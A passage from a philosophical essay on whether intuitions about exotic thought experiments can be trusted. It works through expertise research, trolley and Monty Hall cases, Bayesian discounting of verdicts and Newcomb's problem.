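Rini thinks the experiments show less than they appear to, because moral philosophers already know the runaway train case very well. At first, this familiarity seems to make the results more damaging. Philosophers have taught the case, and some have published on it, so we would expect them to give the answer they settled on years ago, whatever story they read just before. If some of them didn't, we need to know why.

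Some participants may have exaggerated their qualifications or answered without thinking. Others may never have settled on an answer. In a survey that Rini cites, only 47.9 percent of philosophers gave a straightforward answer about the runaway train, while the rest leaned one way or gave a different kind of response. Rini argues that none of this would threaten the expertise defense. The remaining possibility is that philosophers' views change over time. This would be a problem only if they didn't realize it, because a philosopher who knows that her view keeps changing can decide not to build a theory on it. Rini mentions a study by Jennifer Cole Wright in which the order of cases had less effect on judgments that people felt confident about. The participants weren't philosophers, but philosophers may also be able to recognize which of their judgments are unstable.

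The effects in the 2015 experiment were no smaller among people who knew the cases or thought their opinions were stable, which makes most of these explanations less convincing but doesn't rule them out. As Rini suggests, the best test would be to question the same philosophers more than once, record how confident they are, and let them say they aren't sure.

Rini also points out that only a minority of philosophers seem to have been affected by the order, perhaps a quarter in one study and two-fifths in another. But these figures are minimums, because they are differences between two groups. If changing the order switches 40 percent of people from no to yes and 10 percent from yes to no, the groups will differ by only 30 points, even though the order affected half of the people.

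In any case, the reply doesn't help much with exotic cases. Rini relies on John Rawls's idea of considered judgments, the ones a philosopher should use to build a theory. In 1951, Rawls required these judgments to be confident and stable, and to concern cases that are "not especially difficult" and likely to come up in ordinary life. He also excluded all hypothetical cases at that time, although he later dropped that rule. A philosopher who keeps to his original conditions can't use judgments about the teletransporter.

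### When experts fail

Buckwalter concludes that the experiments showing philosophers' mistakes may be evidence that philosophers are experts, since experts in many fields make characteristic mistakes because of their expertise.

In one of Buckwalter's examples, people had to find a word that goes with "plate", "broken" and "shot". The answer is "glass". People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than others because "plate" made them think of home plate and they kept searching among baseball terms. Experienced doctors remembered fewer details of a patient's case than advanced medical students did, apparently because the doctors had learned shortcuts that let them skip details. Buckwalter suspects that philosophers skip details in a similar way. For centuries they assumed that whether someone knows something depends only on things like evidence and truth. Recent experiments suggest that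 people's judgments about knowledge also depend on whether an action is right or wrong, and on what someone ought to do.

These parallels are weak evidence that philosophers judge cases well. Doctors have a record of successful diagnosis, so we regard their lapses as lapses by experts. Without such a record, a person who overlooks details might be an expert or might just be careless. Buckwalter himself says the comparison doesn't show that philosophers have expert intuitions.

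If the comparison is right, it should also make us more cautious about what philosophers say. Philosophers usually invent a case to support or attack a particular theory, and they know in advance which verdict they want. Buckwalter describes an experiment by Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben in which two groups of Yale undergraduates each designed a study of whether having a body matters when people decide if something, such as a company, can have feelings. The researchers told one group to expect that it matters and the other to expect that it doesn't. When they ran the two studies, each produced some evidence for what its designers had expected. An author who writes a story about a scanner on Mars has at least as much freedom as the students did to choose details that produce the desired reaction.

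### Spotting a bad intuition

In *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, Egler and Ross (2018) argue that researchers need to examine particular skills on particular problems instead of asking whether philosophers have expertise in general. Different intuitions come from different mental processes, so they go wrong in different ways. A strong emotional reaction may distort a judgment about pushing someone in front of a train. A judgment about what someone knows is more likely to go wrong because the reader can't ignore facts that the character doesn't know. A skill that prevents one of these mistakes may not prevent the other.

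Philosophers also use stories for different purposes. Parfit used stories about people who divide to argue for a theory of personal identity, while Gendler examined such stories to find out whether people should trust their reactions to them. Evidence that these reactions are unreliable counts against Parfit's use of the stories but supports Gendler's.

Egler and Ross describe one success in detail. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water. Since the stick isn't bent, some philosophers concluded that a person looking at it must be directly aware of something other than the stick. J. L. Austin replied that they had been careless with words like "looks" and "seems". If someone says that a church seems to be Gothic, we normally assume they are inclined to believe it is. The philosophers wanted "looks bent" to describe only the visual appearance, without implying that anyone would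 believe the stick was bent.

Eugen Fischer and colleagues later found that people make this inference about belief even when the context rules it out. Something similar happens in the riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "he's my son", although the boy's father has just died. The word "surgeon" makes many people think of a man, so they don't realize that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the case of the stick, readers know it is straight but still infer that the viewer thinks it is bent. They then find it natural to conclude that she isn't really aware of the stick. Egler and Ross argue that Austin's training in the analysis of ordinary language protected him from this mistake.

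That is a good example of philosophical expertise, and it had support that exotic cases lack. Austin could check what "seems" implies against everyday use, and psychologists could later test it. He learned that an intuition deserved no weight, and he didn't need a better one to learn this. Philosophers could do the same for exotic cases, for example by showing that people deny that the traveller survives because they picture a painful death in the scanner. But ruling out that reason for denying it wouldn't show that he survives.

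### Why philosophers don't practise

Some defenders of expertise think that philosophers deliberately improve their intuitions. *Forming Impressions*, a book on expertise in perception and intuition, describes this as part of philosophical method, continued until the intuitions are like an expert's. If so, philosophers seem to go about it strangely. Andow (2018), in *Why Don’t Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?*, points out that musicians practise scales and mathematics students work through sets of equations, but philosophers never sit down with a list of cases simply to get better at judging them. They consider plenty of cases while writing papers and teaching, but always for some other purpose.

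Andow finds it odd that philosophers who treat intuitions as a main source of evidence would say that this informal practice is enough, or that they have better uses for their time. He suspects that most philosophers don't really believe that training improves intuitions. When a new student gives a strange answer about a case, teachers usually assume that the student has misunderstood it or been distracted by an irrelevant detail, not that the student's intuition is faulty. Some philosophers may even prefer untutored intuitions because they worry that theory will contaminate trained ones.

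Another possible reason is that nobody has the answers. Mathematics students can check their solutions at the back of the book. A philosophy teacher could write a similar list for easy cases, with answers such as "she doesn't know it will rain, because it won't." But nobody could write one for cases about people who divide, and a student who worked through fifty of those cases without an answer list would mostly become quicker and more confident. Andow is less pessimistic about feedback. He thinks philosophers get quite a lot of indirect confirmation of their intuitions, enough to expect some improvement from experience, although this confirmation is rarely fast, clear or completely reliable.

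Mizrahi goes further than Andow and argues that training can't improve intuitions at all. He relies on philosophers who compare intuition with perception, and says that no amount of training will stop the sky from looking blue. This argument is too broad, because training can change how things strike people when they have something to learn from. Neonatal nurses, for example, learned to see signs of infection that they had once overlooked. But people judging the teletransporter case have nothing to learn from.

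### From ordinary boards to random ones

Buckwalter describes a chess experiment that helps clarify how skill might carry over from ordinary cases to exotic ones. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon showed players positions with about 25 pieces and then asked them to recall where the pieces had been. When the positions came from real games, strong players recalled them much better than weaker ones. Players remembered mirror images of real positions less well, but the strong players kept a clear advantage. When a computer had shuffled the pieces at random, the strong players did not do significantly better than the weaker ones. Gobet and Simon found elsewhere that skill helps a little even on random boards, but most of the advantage depends on patterns that players have learned from real games.

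The mirror-image boards are like the case of the seven-legged visitor who wants to find a library. Both look unfamiliar but keep most of the relations that matter. The random boards are more like the middle of the Combined Spectrum, where the features people rely on no longer go together in any way they have learned. The comparison isn't perfect, because remembering a position is a different task from judging one. It also favors philosophers, because they may not know that they judge ordinary cases well, whereas chess players know that they have mastered the ordinary game.

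Philosophers' training still helps them read a story about teletransportation carefully, distinguish similarity from identity, and notice that two verdicts conflict. They may also find a way to break a case that looks exotic into simple judgments that anyone can make, as Hawke and Schoonen did with Paul's search for his wife, but then the case wasn't exotic in the sense defined earlier. When a case can't be broken up this way, the training doesn't correct the verdict itself, even if someone has spent years thinking about dividing people or superintelligent machines. We should therefore take a philosopher seriously when she says that a case contains a confusion or that ordinary judgment can settle it. If she says only that it seems obvious to her that the traveller dies, her training gives us little reason to trust her more than anyone else who has understood the story.

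## When a far-fetched case is a fair test and how much weight it can bear

A story can be useful in philosophy even if nobody trusts the reactions it provokes. G. A. Cohen described a man whose legs are paralyzed and who feels great pain when he moves his arms. Cohen thought egalitarians would give this man a wheelchair even if he were as happy as everyone else, and painkillers even though his arms work. The story illustrates the claim that egalitarians care about both people's resources and their welfare. A reader who found it confusing could skip it and consider the claim directly, so doubts about intuition hardly matter here, though they matter more when a story is used for something other than illustration.

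### What a case is for

Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, distinguishes five uses of imaginary cases, including illustration and supplying the premises of a derivation. As an example of the second, David Estlund imagines two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient needs an operation. If Slice cuts and Patch sews, the patient lives. If Slice cuts alone, the patient dies, and if Patch sews alone, the patient suffers for nothing. Dowding treats this as a small game in which the best outcome is that both act, the next best is that neither does, and the worst is that only one does. It follows from this ranking, whatever anyone feels about it, that a doctor who wants the best outcome for the patient has reason to act only if the other will. But the ranking doesn't determine who is to blame if both doctors stay at home. As Dowding notes, the hospital's administrators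 may have failed to bring them together, and we need the details of the story to judge that.

Philosophers also compare pairs of cases to isolate one factor. Philippa Foot compared a judge, who can stop a deadly riot only by framing and executing an innocent man, with the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer away from five workers towards one. The driver may steer, but the judge may not frame the man. Foot explained this by saying that the driver will kill somebody either way, while the judge would be killing one person to save others. Judith Thomson tested this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch, who kills nobody if he does nothing. She thought that he may still divert the tram. She also imagined a surgeon who has caused five patients' organs to fail and could save them by cutting up a healthy visitor. He would be killing one person to avoid having killed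 five, and it still seems wrong. So Foot's distinction can't be the whole explanation.

Comparing two cases gives some protection against a reader's bias. A reader who is too harsh about killing in general will be too harsh about both cases, so the difference between the two verdicts may be unaffected. Dowding cites experiments by Joshua Greene in which about four-fifths of people approved of the bystander switching the tram, but fewer than a third approved of saving the five in Greene's comparison stories. That gap needs explaining even though people disagree about each case. Comparison doesn't help, though, if whatever distorts the judgment affects only one of the cases.

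Even a correct comparison may show less than its author hopes. James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead for the inheritance. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, sees the child slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The two men seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan replied that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases can still make a difference in another. In Kagan's own pair, Ludwig leaves Sylvia to drown in one story and runs her over in the other, both times to protect his boat from some rocks. Running her over seems worse. Stoner and Swartwood use the verdict on Smith and Jones as an example of a clear and credible judgment that doesn't conflict with the belief Rachels was attacking.

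One exception is enough to refute a universal claim. If torture is always wrong, it must be wrong even when officials know that a bomb is about to kill thousands and that torturing their prisoner is the only way to find it. Many people judge that torture would be permissible in that case, and if they are right, the universal claim is false. Some people have gone on to argue that governments should therefore be able to torture suspects, but this treats the story as a model of a real decision. Henry Shue explained that this is a mistake because the story adds advantages that real interrogators lack, such as certainty that they have the right person, and leaves out the drawbacks of real torture. Stoner and Swartwood compare the mistake to reading *Les Misérables* and concluding that theft should be legal because Jean Valjean was right to steal bread for hungry children.

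### When the verdict is the evidence

The doubt about exotic cases is most serious when someone offers a bare verdict as evidence that a claim is true or false. Klampfer (2018), in *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*, attacks only this use of stories in ethics. He does not object to asking what would happen if everyone did the same, or how we would like to be on the receiving end. When a pollster asks whether torturing a suspected terrorist can be justified, we treat the answers as information about what the public thinks. Klampfer asks why the answers should count as some evidence about whether torture *is* justified when a philosopher poses the same question as a thought experiment.

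Jeff McMahan, whom Klampfer quotes, points out that real historical examples bring irrelevant associations with them, which an invented case can leave out. This is a reason to think that people's answers about a well-made invented case will be better than their answers about a famous war, but not that either set of answers is mostly true.

Stoner and Swartwood reply instead that a case is a way of showing readers that two of their own beliefs conflict, and that verdicts aren't data at all. In a story by Alastair Norcross, Fred can enjoy chocolate only after taking an extract from the glands of tortured puppies, so he tortures puppies in his basement. Readers who condemn Fred but eat factory-farmed meat have to explain the difference, change their minds about the meat, or decide that Fred does nothing wrong. The story can show them this problem even if they have no special talent for detecting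 moral truths.

However, this reply only postpones the question of reliability. Once readers notice the conflict, they must choose which belief to give up, and according to Stoner and Swartwood, someone who presents a case argues that the response to it is *more reliable* than the belief under attack. That is easy to accept about Fred, because people know what it is to hurt an animal for fun. It is much less obvious about the middle of Parfit's Combined Spectrum, where a reader might just as reasonably give up the verdict on the case.

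### Irrelevant, or too hard to judge?

In 2011, Jakob Elster examined two objections to outlandish cases in ethics. The first is that moral principles are meant to guide people in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. The second is that we lack the competence to judge such cases. Only the second is about the reliability of intuition, because people could judge a case perfectly and it might still be irrelevant to the question they were trying to answer.

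Walsh (2020), in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments*, argues that whether a far-fetched case is relevant depends on the argument in which it appears. He starts from Parfit's story of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a son and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life, although his life is worth living. If she had waited a few years, she would have had a different child, so it is hard to say that she harmed this one. Walsh then supposes that human beings could pause a pregnancy until conditions improved, as kangaroos can. The girl could then have had the same son at eighteen, and having him at fourteen would look much more like harming him. But this has no bearing on whether the actual girl harmed her son, because she had no such option and we are asking what we can hold her responsible for.

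Another of Walsh's examples is a world in which fetuses grow in incubators. Someone could use it against the claim that in every possible world women should have more say than men over a pregnancy, but not to show that women should have no more say now, when they are the ones who are pregnant.

Walsh is less convincing about Michael Tooley's kittens. Tooley imagined a chemical that would make a kitten grow up with a mind like a human adult's. If killing a fetus is seriously wrong because the fetus could become a person, he argued, then it would be just as wrong to kill a kitten one could have injected. Tooley thought this absurd and rejected the principle. Walsh objects that we make our decisions in a world without the chemical. But the principle covers all potential persons, including the kittens, whether or not anyone ever makes the chemical. An opponent of abortion could limit the principle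 to beings that will develop without an injection, but would then have to defend that limit.

The objection from irrelevance therefore doesn't work against claims that are supposed to hold everywhere, and Parfit wrote that even an impossibility may test a moral principle. The objection from incompetence is harder to answer, because people have no practice in judging impossible cases, even when a principle covers them.

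### Inside the story and outside it

The philosopher James Wilson describes the two problems using the distinction in experimental research between internal and external validity. Dowding explains the distinction with an imagined study of elections, in which researchers show people a candidate's speech and photograph and change only the colour of the candidate's hair. The study has internal validity if the change in hair colour is what causes a change in support, and external validity if hair colour also matters in real elections, where voters know many other things about the candidates. Philosophers of science use the same distinction, and *Putting the ‘Experiment’ back into the ‘Thought Experiment’* (Sartori 2023) applies it to scientific thought experiments.

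A philosophical story is internally valid only if people judge the situation it describes and their verdict depends on the feature the author wants to test. One of Thomson's stories about abortion shows how this can fail. Seeds that grow into people drift through the air, and one gets through a defective window screen and takes root in the carpet. Readers must decide whether it has a right to stay there. Dowding asks whether the result would be a person or something that only resembles one, and whether such beings mix with ordinary people. Readers who answer these questions differently are not judging the same situation.

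A missing fact causes trouble only when the verdict depends on it. The seven-legged visitor from space is about as fantastic as a person-seed and much easier to judge. We don't know how the visitor's species reproduces either, but we don't need to know that to see that eating it would be wrong. Dowding's conclusion that the problem gets worse as stories get more fantastic is therefore too simple.

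Jonathan Haidt's story about two adult siblings can fail in both ways. They sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Nearly everyone Haidt asked said this was wrong, but many gave reasons the story rules out, such as the danger to a child. They may have been judging a more realistic story than the one they heard. A philosopher who sticks to the story might decide that these siblings did nothing wrong. Dowding says this verdict would imply nothing about real siblings, because contraception sometimes fails and people reveal secrets. The verdict would still count against the claim that incest is wrong in every conceivable situation, because a counterexample to a universal claim needs much less external validity than a guide to conduct does.

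Physicists also describe things that don't exist, such as a lever with a perfectly rigid beam and no friction, but they can usually work out how far a real lever will depart from it. Ethics has no formula for working out how much to correct a verdict about an imagined case when applying it to a real one. Peter Singer argued from the duty to rescue a child from a shallow pond to a duty to help the world's poor. Dowding points out that if a child fell into the pond every day, it might be better to persuade the neighbours to help build a fence. Singer knew that rescuing the child differs from helping the poor and argued separately that distance and the presence of other possible helpers don't matter, so his conclusion depends on those arguments as well as on the verdict about the pond.

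### A hundred doors

In 2017, Stoner and Swartwood set out three conditions for a successful case. Most of the intended readers must reach a definite verdict, they must still endorse it on reflection, and it must really conflict with the belief under attack. A case can meet all three conditions however strange it is, and a realistic one can fail. They think one of McMahan's stories fails the second condition. In it, a woman takes an aphrodisiac although she knows it is likely to make any child she conceives disabled. Readers may condemn her at once, but Elizabeth Barnes has pointed out that the story appeals to prejudices about mothers, disabled children and women's sexual pleasure.

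Reflection can remove a bias readers know about. It helps less with a heuristic they don't know they are using, so a verdict could meet all three conditions and still be wrong.

Stoner and Swartwood (2025) argue in *In Defense of the Trolley Method* that a more extreme case is sometimes easier to judge. They are replying to a critic who called extreme cases useless for everyday ethics. Their example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three doors, only one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door, which has nothing behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Many people think switching makes no difference. Now suppose there are a hundred doors, and after the contestant chooses one, the host opens ninety-eight others, all empty. It now seems obvious that the contestant should switch to the other closed door, and this helps people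 see that they should also switch when there are three doors.

The extreme case leads to the right answer. The contestant's first choice has a one in a hundred chance of being right. The host knows where the prize is and never reveals it, so if the first choice was wrong, the prize must be behind the other closed door. Switching therefore wins 99 times in 100. With *n* doors it wins (*n* − 1)/*n* of the time, which is two-thirds when there are three. Anyone can check this by playing the game with a pack of cards.

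The calculation also shows when the intuition would be wrong. Suppose the host doesn't know where the prize is and opens ninety-eight doors at random. In 10,000 games, the contestant's first choice is right about 100 times, and all the opened doors are then empty. In the other 9,900 games, the prize is behind one of the other ninety-nine doors. The host leaves that door closed about once in ninety-nine games, or about 100 times. So when all ninety-eight opened doors are empty, the prize is equally likely to be behind either closed door, and switching makes no difference. Many people would probably still find it obvious that they should switch, because the contestant sees the same thing as when the host knows where the prize is. Without the calculation, it would be hard to convince them that the host's knowledge matters.

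Stoner and Swartwood hope that a story of Peter Unger's can clarify our thinking about charity, as the hundred-door case does for probability. Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti, which he parks near a railway siding. He could save a child from an oncoming train by diverting it into the car, but he lets the child die. Nearly everyone thinks this is monstrous. Unger uses the case to argue against the belief that large sacrifices for strangers are admirable but never required.

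The verdict on Bob seems trustworthy, because people have plenty of practice judging someone who puts a possession before a life. In the terms used above, the story has good internal validity. But applying that verdict to a monthly budget is harder than applying the answer for a hundred doors to the Monty Hall problem with three. Only the number of doors changes there, and a proof covers every number. Bob's situation differs in several ways from that of a person deciding how much to give to charity. He is the only one who can help, he can see the child, and he will probably never face the choice again. People who disagree about charity disagree about whether such differences matter, and nobody can settle that by calculation.

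Making a case more extreme can also make it harder to judge, as when someone replaces a thousand headaches with a trillion. The hundred-door version of the Monty Hall problem works because the larger number makes the host's help easier to notice. An author who exaggerates a philosophical case should be able to say what readers will notice in the new version that they missed in the original, and why it was also present there.

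### Three ways of handling doubtful verdicts

If some verdicts about cases are wrong and we can't tell which, Machery would, for the reasons given earlier, suspend judgment about all philosophical cases except those known to elicit reliable judgments. According to Strohminger's review of his book, his second argument, based on disagreement, exempts only cases known not to divide people who are equally well placed to judge. Both exceptions put the burden of proof on the person who wants to use a verdict, so someone who thinks up a new case can't use it to test a theory until there is evidence that people judge it well.

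Jonathan Weinberg favours a restriction that varies with the case. In 2007 he proposed judging a source by how well we can detect and correct its mistakes, which he called its hopefulness. Sight makes mistakes, but someone who misreads a road sign can walk closer, ask a friend or discover that they have arrived in the wrong town. Perrin, in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, reconstructs Weinberg's argument that philosophers' appeals to intuition lack this quality and criticizes the standard. One difficulty is that a source could in principle be right nearly all the time even if nobody could catch its occasional mistakes, and ignoring such a source seems wasteful. But we would need some reason to believe that it was right so often, and that reason is hard to find without a way of catching mistakes.

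Williamson thinks philosophers can keep using verdicts about cases, but should change how they respond when a verdict conflicts with a theory. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he warns against overfitting, a mistake familiar to scientists who work with large amounts of data. Suppose a researcher measures how far a spring stretches under ten different weights and misreads the ruler once. The other nine points lie close to a straight line. A complicated curve could pass through all ten, but it would bend to reach the wrong one and would probably predict the next measurement badly. The straight line is the better theory even though it misses a point.

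Williamson thinks philosophers have often chosen complicated theories in order to fit every verdict about cases. Someone proposes a definition, someone else produces a counterexample, the first person adds a clause, and this goes on for decades without producing an agreed definition. Each new clause makes the theory fit one more verdict, but some of the verdicts are mistaken. Williamson recommends simpler theories that fit the verdicts a little less closely, and he wants philosophers to learn how heuristics produce errors so that they can discard the mistaken verdicts.

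A small calculation supports him. If each of twenty verdicts has a 90 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. So a theory that agrees with all of them is very likely wrong about something, and we should expect the true theory to conflict with about two.

However, Williamson's advice is harder to follow because the errors that heuristics cause aren't independent. Misreading a ruler once puts one point off the line, but a badly printed scale moves every point and may still leave them all on a line. The suppositional heuristic seems to cause the second kind of error. It suggests a simple rule for the probability of "if" sentences, and a great many verdicts agree with that rule, so a preference for simple theories wouldn't have exposed the contradictions that Williamson found.

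A theory's simplicity also doesn't justify dismissing every verdict that conflicts with it. A utilitarian could defend a very simple theory by calling the verdict about the surgeon and the healthy visitor an error, and could do the same for each new counterexample. To avoid dismissing verdicts automatically, we need some idea of how reliable each one is.

The three policies lead to similar advice about whether Parfit's traveller survives. Machery would suspend judgment, Weinberg could point out that nobody knows how to catch a mistake about it, and Williamson could let a good theory override the intuition. They differ more over cases like the stopped clock, where the usual verdict has some support but changes with the wording of the question. Machery would seemingly leave such a verdict out of the argument, while Williamson would let it count a little.

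### The arithmetic of discounting

A verdict supports a claim to the extent that people are more likely to give it if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a judge is right with probability *r* whichever answer is true. We can then use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to multiply the odds in favour of the judge's answer by *r*/(1 − *r*). If the odds were even to begin with, our confidence in the answer becomes *r*.

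The table also shows how confident we should be in a theory after hearing a verdict against it, if we were 80 percent confident in it before. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that either the theory or the verdict is true, but not both.

| Judge's reliability | Odds of the verdict multiply by | Confidence in the verdict, starting from 50% | Confidence in the opposing theory, starting from 80% |
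|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 17% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% | 57% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 80% |

The theory starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. A contrary verdict from a judge who is right 95 percent of the time divides those odds by 19, leaving them at almost 5 to 1 against the theory. If the judge is right 60 percent of the time, the verdict divides the odds by 1.5, leaving them at about 2.7 to 1 in favour. A verdict from this less reliable judge is a reason to re-examine the theory, but a poor reason to abandon it or add a clause to it.

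We usually don't know how reliable a judge is about exotic cases. If we think the judge is equally likely to be 95 percent or 25 percent reliable, we should give a single verdict the same weight as one from a judge who is 60 percent reliable, since that is the average. A verdict can therefore be evidence even when we are unsure how reliable the judge is. But if we have no idea whether the judge is better or worse than chance, the average may be close to 50 percent, and then the verdict should hardly change our view.

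The table also assumes that the judge is equally good at recognizing both answers. People who are afraid of the teletransporter might say that the traveller dies whether or not he does. Suppose they would say so 90 percent of the time if the machine killed people and 80 percent of the time if it didn't. If we start out 50 percent confident in each answer, hearing them say that he dies should raise our confidence in his death to only about 53 percent. Hearing them say that he survives should raise our confidence in his survival to about 67 percent, because they would say this 20 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false.

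Many weak verdicts add up to a strong one if the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose we start out 50 percent confident in an answer, and ten independent judges, each right 60 percent of the time, all give that answer. Each verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.5, so all ten multiply them by about 58, and our confidence rises to more than 98 percent.

Now suppose that all ten judges follow the same heuristic, which gives the right answer in 60 percent of such cases. Once we have heard the first judge, we know what the other nine will say, so their agreement adds nothing and our confidence should stay at 60 percent. This may be common, because Williamson describes some of the heuristics behind philosophical paradoxes as "humanly universal".

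Even a small suspicion that the judges share a heuristic should make their agreement much less convincing. Suppose we start with a 10 percent chance that they share one and a 90 percent chance that they are independent. If they share a heuristic, they are certain to agree. If they are independent, all ten will be right only about 0.6 percent of the time and all ten wrong about 0.01 percent of the time. So when all ten agree, they most likely share a heuristic, and our confidence in their answer should rise from 50 percent to only about 62 percent.

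Real groups of philosophers or survey participants are rarely unanimous. A very large survey can establish precisely how many people say that the traveller dies, but once we know that figure, asking another thousand people who think in the same way won't help us decide whether they are right. We would learn more from someone who reached an answer by a different method, such as settling an argument about the Monty Hall problem by simulating the game with cards a few hundred times.

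## Perfect predictors and Newcomb's problem

No observation could settle whether Parfit's traveller survives, but anyone could watch people play Newcomb's problem and count their winnings. Both sides agree about who would usually leave with more money. They have still disagreed since 1969 about what a player should do, so a lack of feedback can't be the only problem with this case.

### One box or two

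A predictor examines you and predicts what you will do. You then enter a room with two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. You know that the predictor has usually been right about other people, and that nobody can change the contents now.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
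|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. You have no reason to think you are an exception, so it seems you should take one box. But the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way taking both pays $1,000 more. Robert Nozick, who first discussed the problem in print, imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box and would want you to take both, whatever it contains.

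According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news if you performed it, which here means taking one box. According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects, which means taking both. The two theories rarely conflict in ordinary life. Studying, for example, is good news about next week's exam because it improves your mark. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is good news about something it can't affect, and people have had little practice judging such acts.

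The predictor doesn't have to be perfect, or even very good, for the theories to conflict. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *R*, whichever choice a person makes. By EDT, taking one box is worth *R* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One box is worth more when

*R* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which simplifies to *R* > 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, the values are $900,000 and $101,000. With one who is right 51 percent of the time, they are $510,000 and $491,000. CDT uses the probability *p* that the opaque box is full, which is the same whatever you do. One box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 and both are worth exactly $1,000 more, however accurate the predictor is.

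Nozick nevertheless thought that accuracy mattered. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. If he was right about people's reactions, the intuition in favour of one box is poor evidence for EDT, because it disappears at an accuracy where EDT still favours one box, with an expected payoff of $600,000 against $401,000 for both.

### How philosophers and other people choose

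In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, whose results are on PhilArchive, 31 percent of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21 percent towards one, while 47 percent gave another answer. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for that year, 39 percent favoured two boxes and 31 percent favoured one. The 2020 figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough, so the rise in support for both answers may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

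If there is one right answer, at most about 60 percent of the philosophers who took a side in 2009 had found it. Discounted for this disagreement, the group's verdict should hardly move anyone who hasn't heard the arguments. Specialists agree more, with 73 percent of the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 survey favouring two boxes and 21 percent favouring one. They know the arguments best, which is a reason to take them seriously. But years of watching the game wouldn't have trained their intuitions, because two-boxers already expect anyone who takes both boxes to leave with $1,000.

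In a 1992 experiment described in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of the problem. After dozens of other questions, they told participants that a program from MIT had used their answers to predict their final choice. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or none. Supposedly, 92 percent of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. Under EDT, the expected value is then 230 points for taking only the second box and 62.5 for taking both. Although the program didn't exist and only about a dollar was at stake, 65 percent of participants took one box.

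Shafir and Tversky mainly studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking" and suggested that it also explains why people take one box. But someone who deliberately followed EDT could show the same pattern, because an act can't give a person evidence about something they already know, so the pattern doesn't prove that one-boxers are confused.

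A larger experiment gives reason to doubt that people who choose one box are carefully applying EDT. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a sure dollar and a second box containing $3 or nothing. Between 41 and 45 percent took only the second box when an AI system had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 15 to 26 percent when a random device had filled it. The AI made no predictions, and the researchers made no claims about its accuracy.

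In the larger of the two studies behind these figures, participants estimated on average that the AI would be right about 62 percent of the time. So Nozick seems to have been wrong about what people do at modest accuracy. But with prizes of $1 and $3, EDT favours one box only when *R* is above two-thirds, which is higher than the average estimate. Some participants presumably gave estimates above two-thirds, but if participants had based their choices on these estimates, one-boxers should have rated the AI higher than two-boxers did. Naito and Shirado found no clear difference, and suggest instead that the two groups reasoned differently about the prediction.

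Feedback helped only partly. In another of their studies, some participants played five rounds in which the second box was always empty. They saw the result each time, but 31 percent took only that box in the last round.

### Is the problem too strange to teach anything?

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything people naturally take the problem to involve. José Luis Bermúdez wasn't sure that Mackie had covered every possibility, but he saw little point in thinking up "increasingly baroque explanations" of the predictor's powers. He examined several real-life decisions that philosophers had offered as examples and rejected them all. He then challenged anyone who thinks the problem gives us reason to rethink EDT to describe a case in full, including how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities the case requires.

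Part of this complaint is that the case lacks background, which was also Wilkes's complaint about stories of people who divide. Most versions don't explain how the predictor works, so readers who picture a shrewd psychologist may be judging a different case from readers who picture something close to a time traveller.

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, agrees that the problem is science fiction and says it "never has faced and never will face any real person." But he argues that some real decisions have the same structure. One example is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. Another is a selfish voter's choice of whether to vote, because she may take her own decision to vote as a sign that others who share her politics will vote too.

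Ahmed also uses a variant to answer an argument for CDT. Two-boxers argue that one-boxers could have done better by taking both boxes, whatever was in the opaque box. In the variant, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing and the transparent one is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, you must bet on whether the predictor was right about you. You win $25 or lose $75 if you bet that the predictor was right, and win $75 or lose $25 if you bet that it was wrong. If the predictor is right more than three-quarters of the time, both CDT and EDT favour the first bet.

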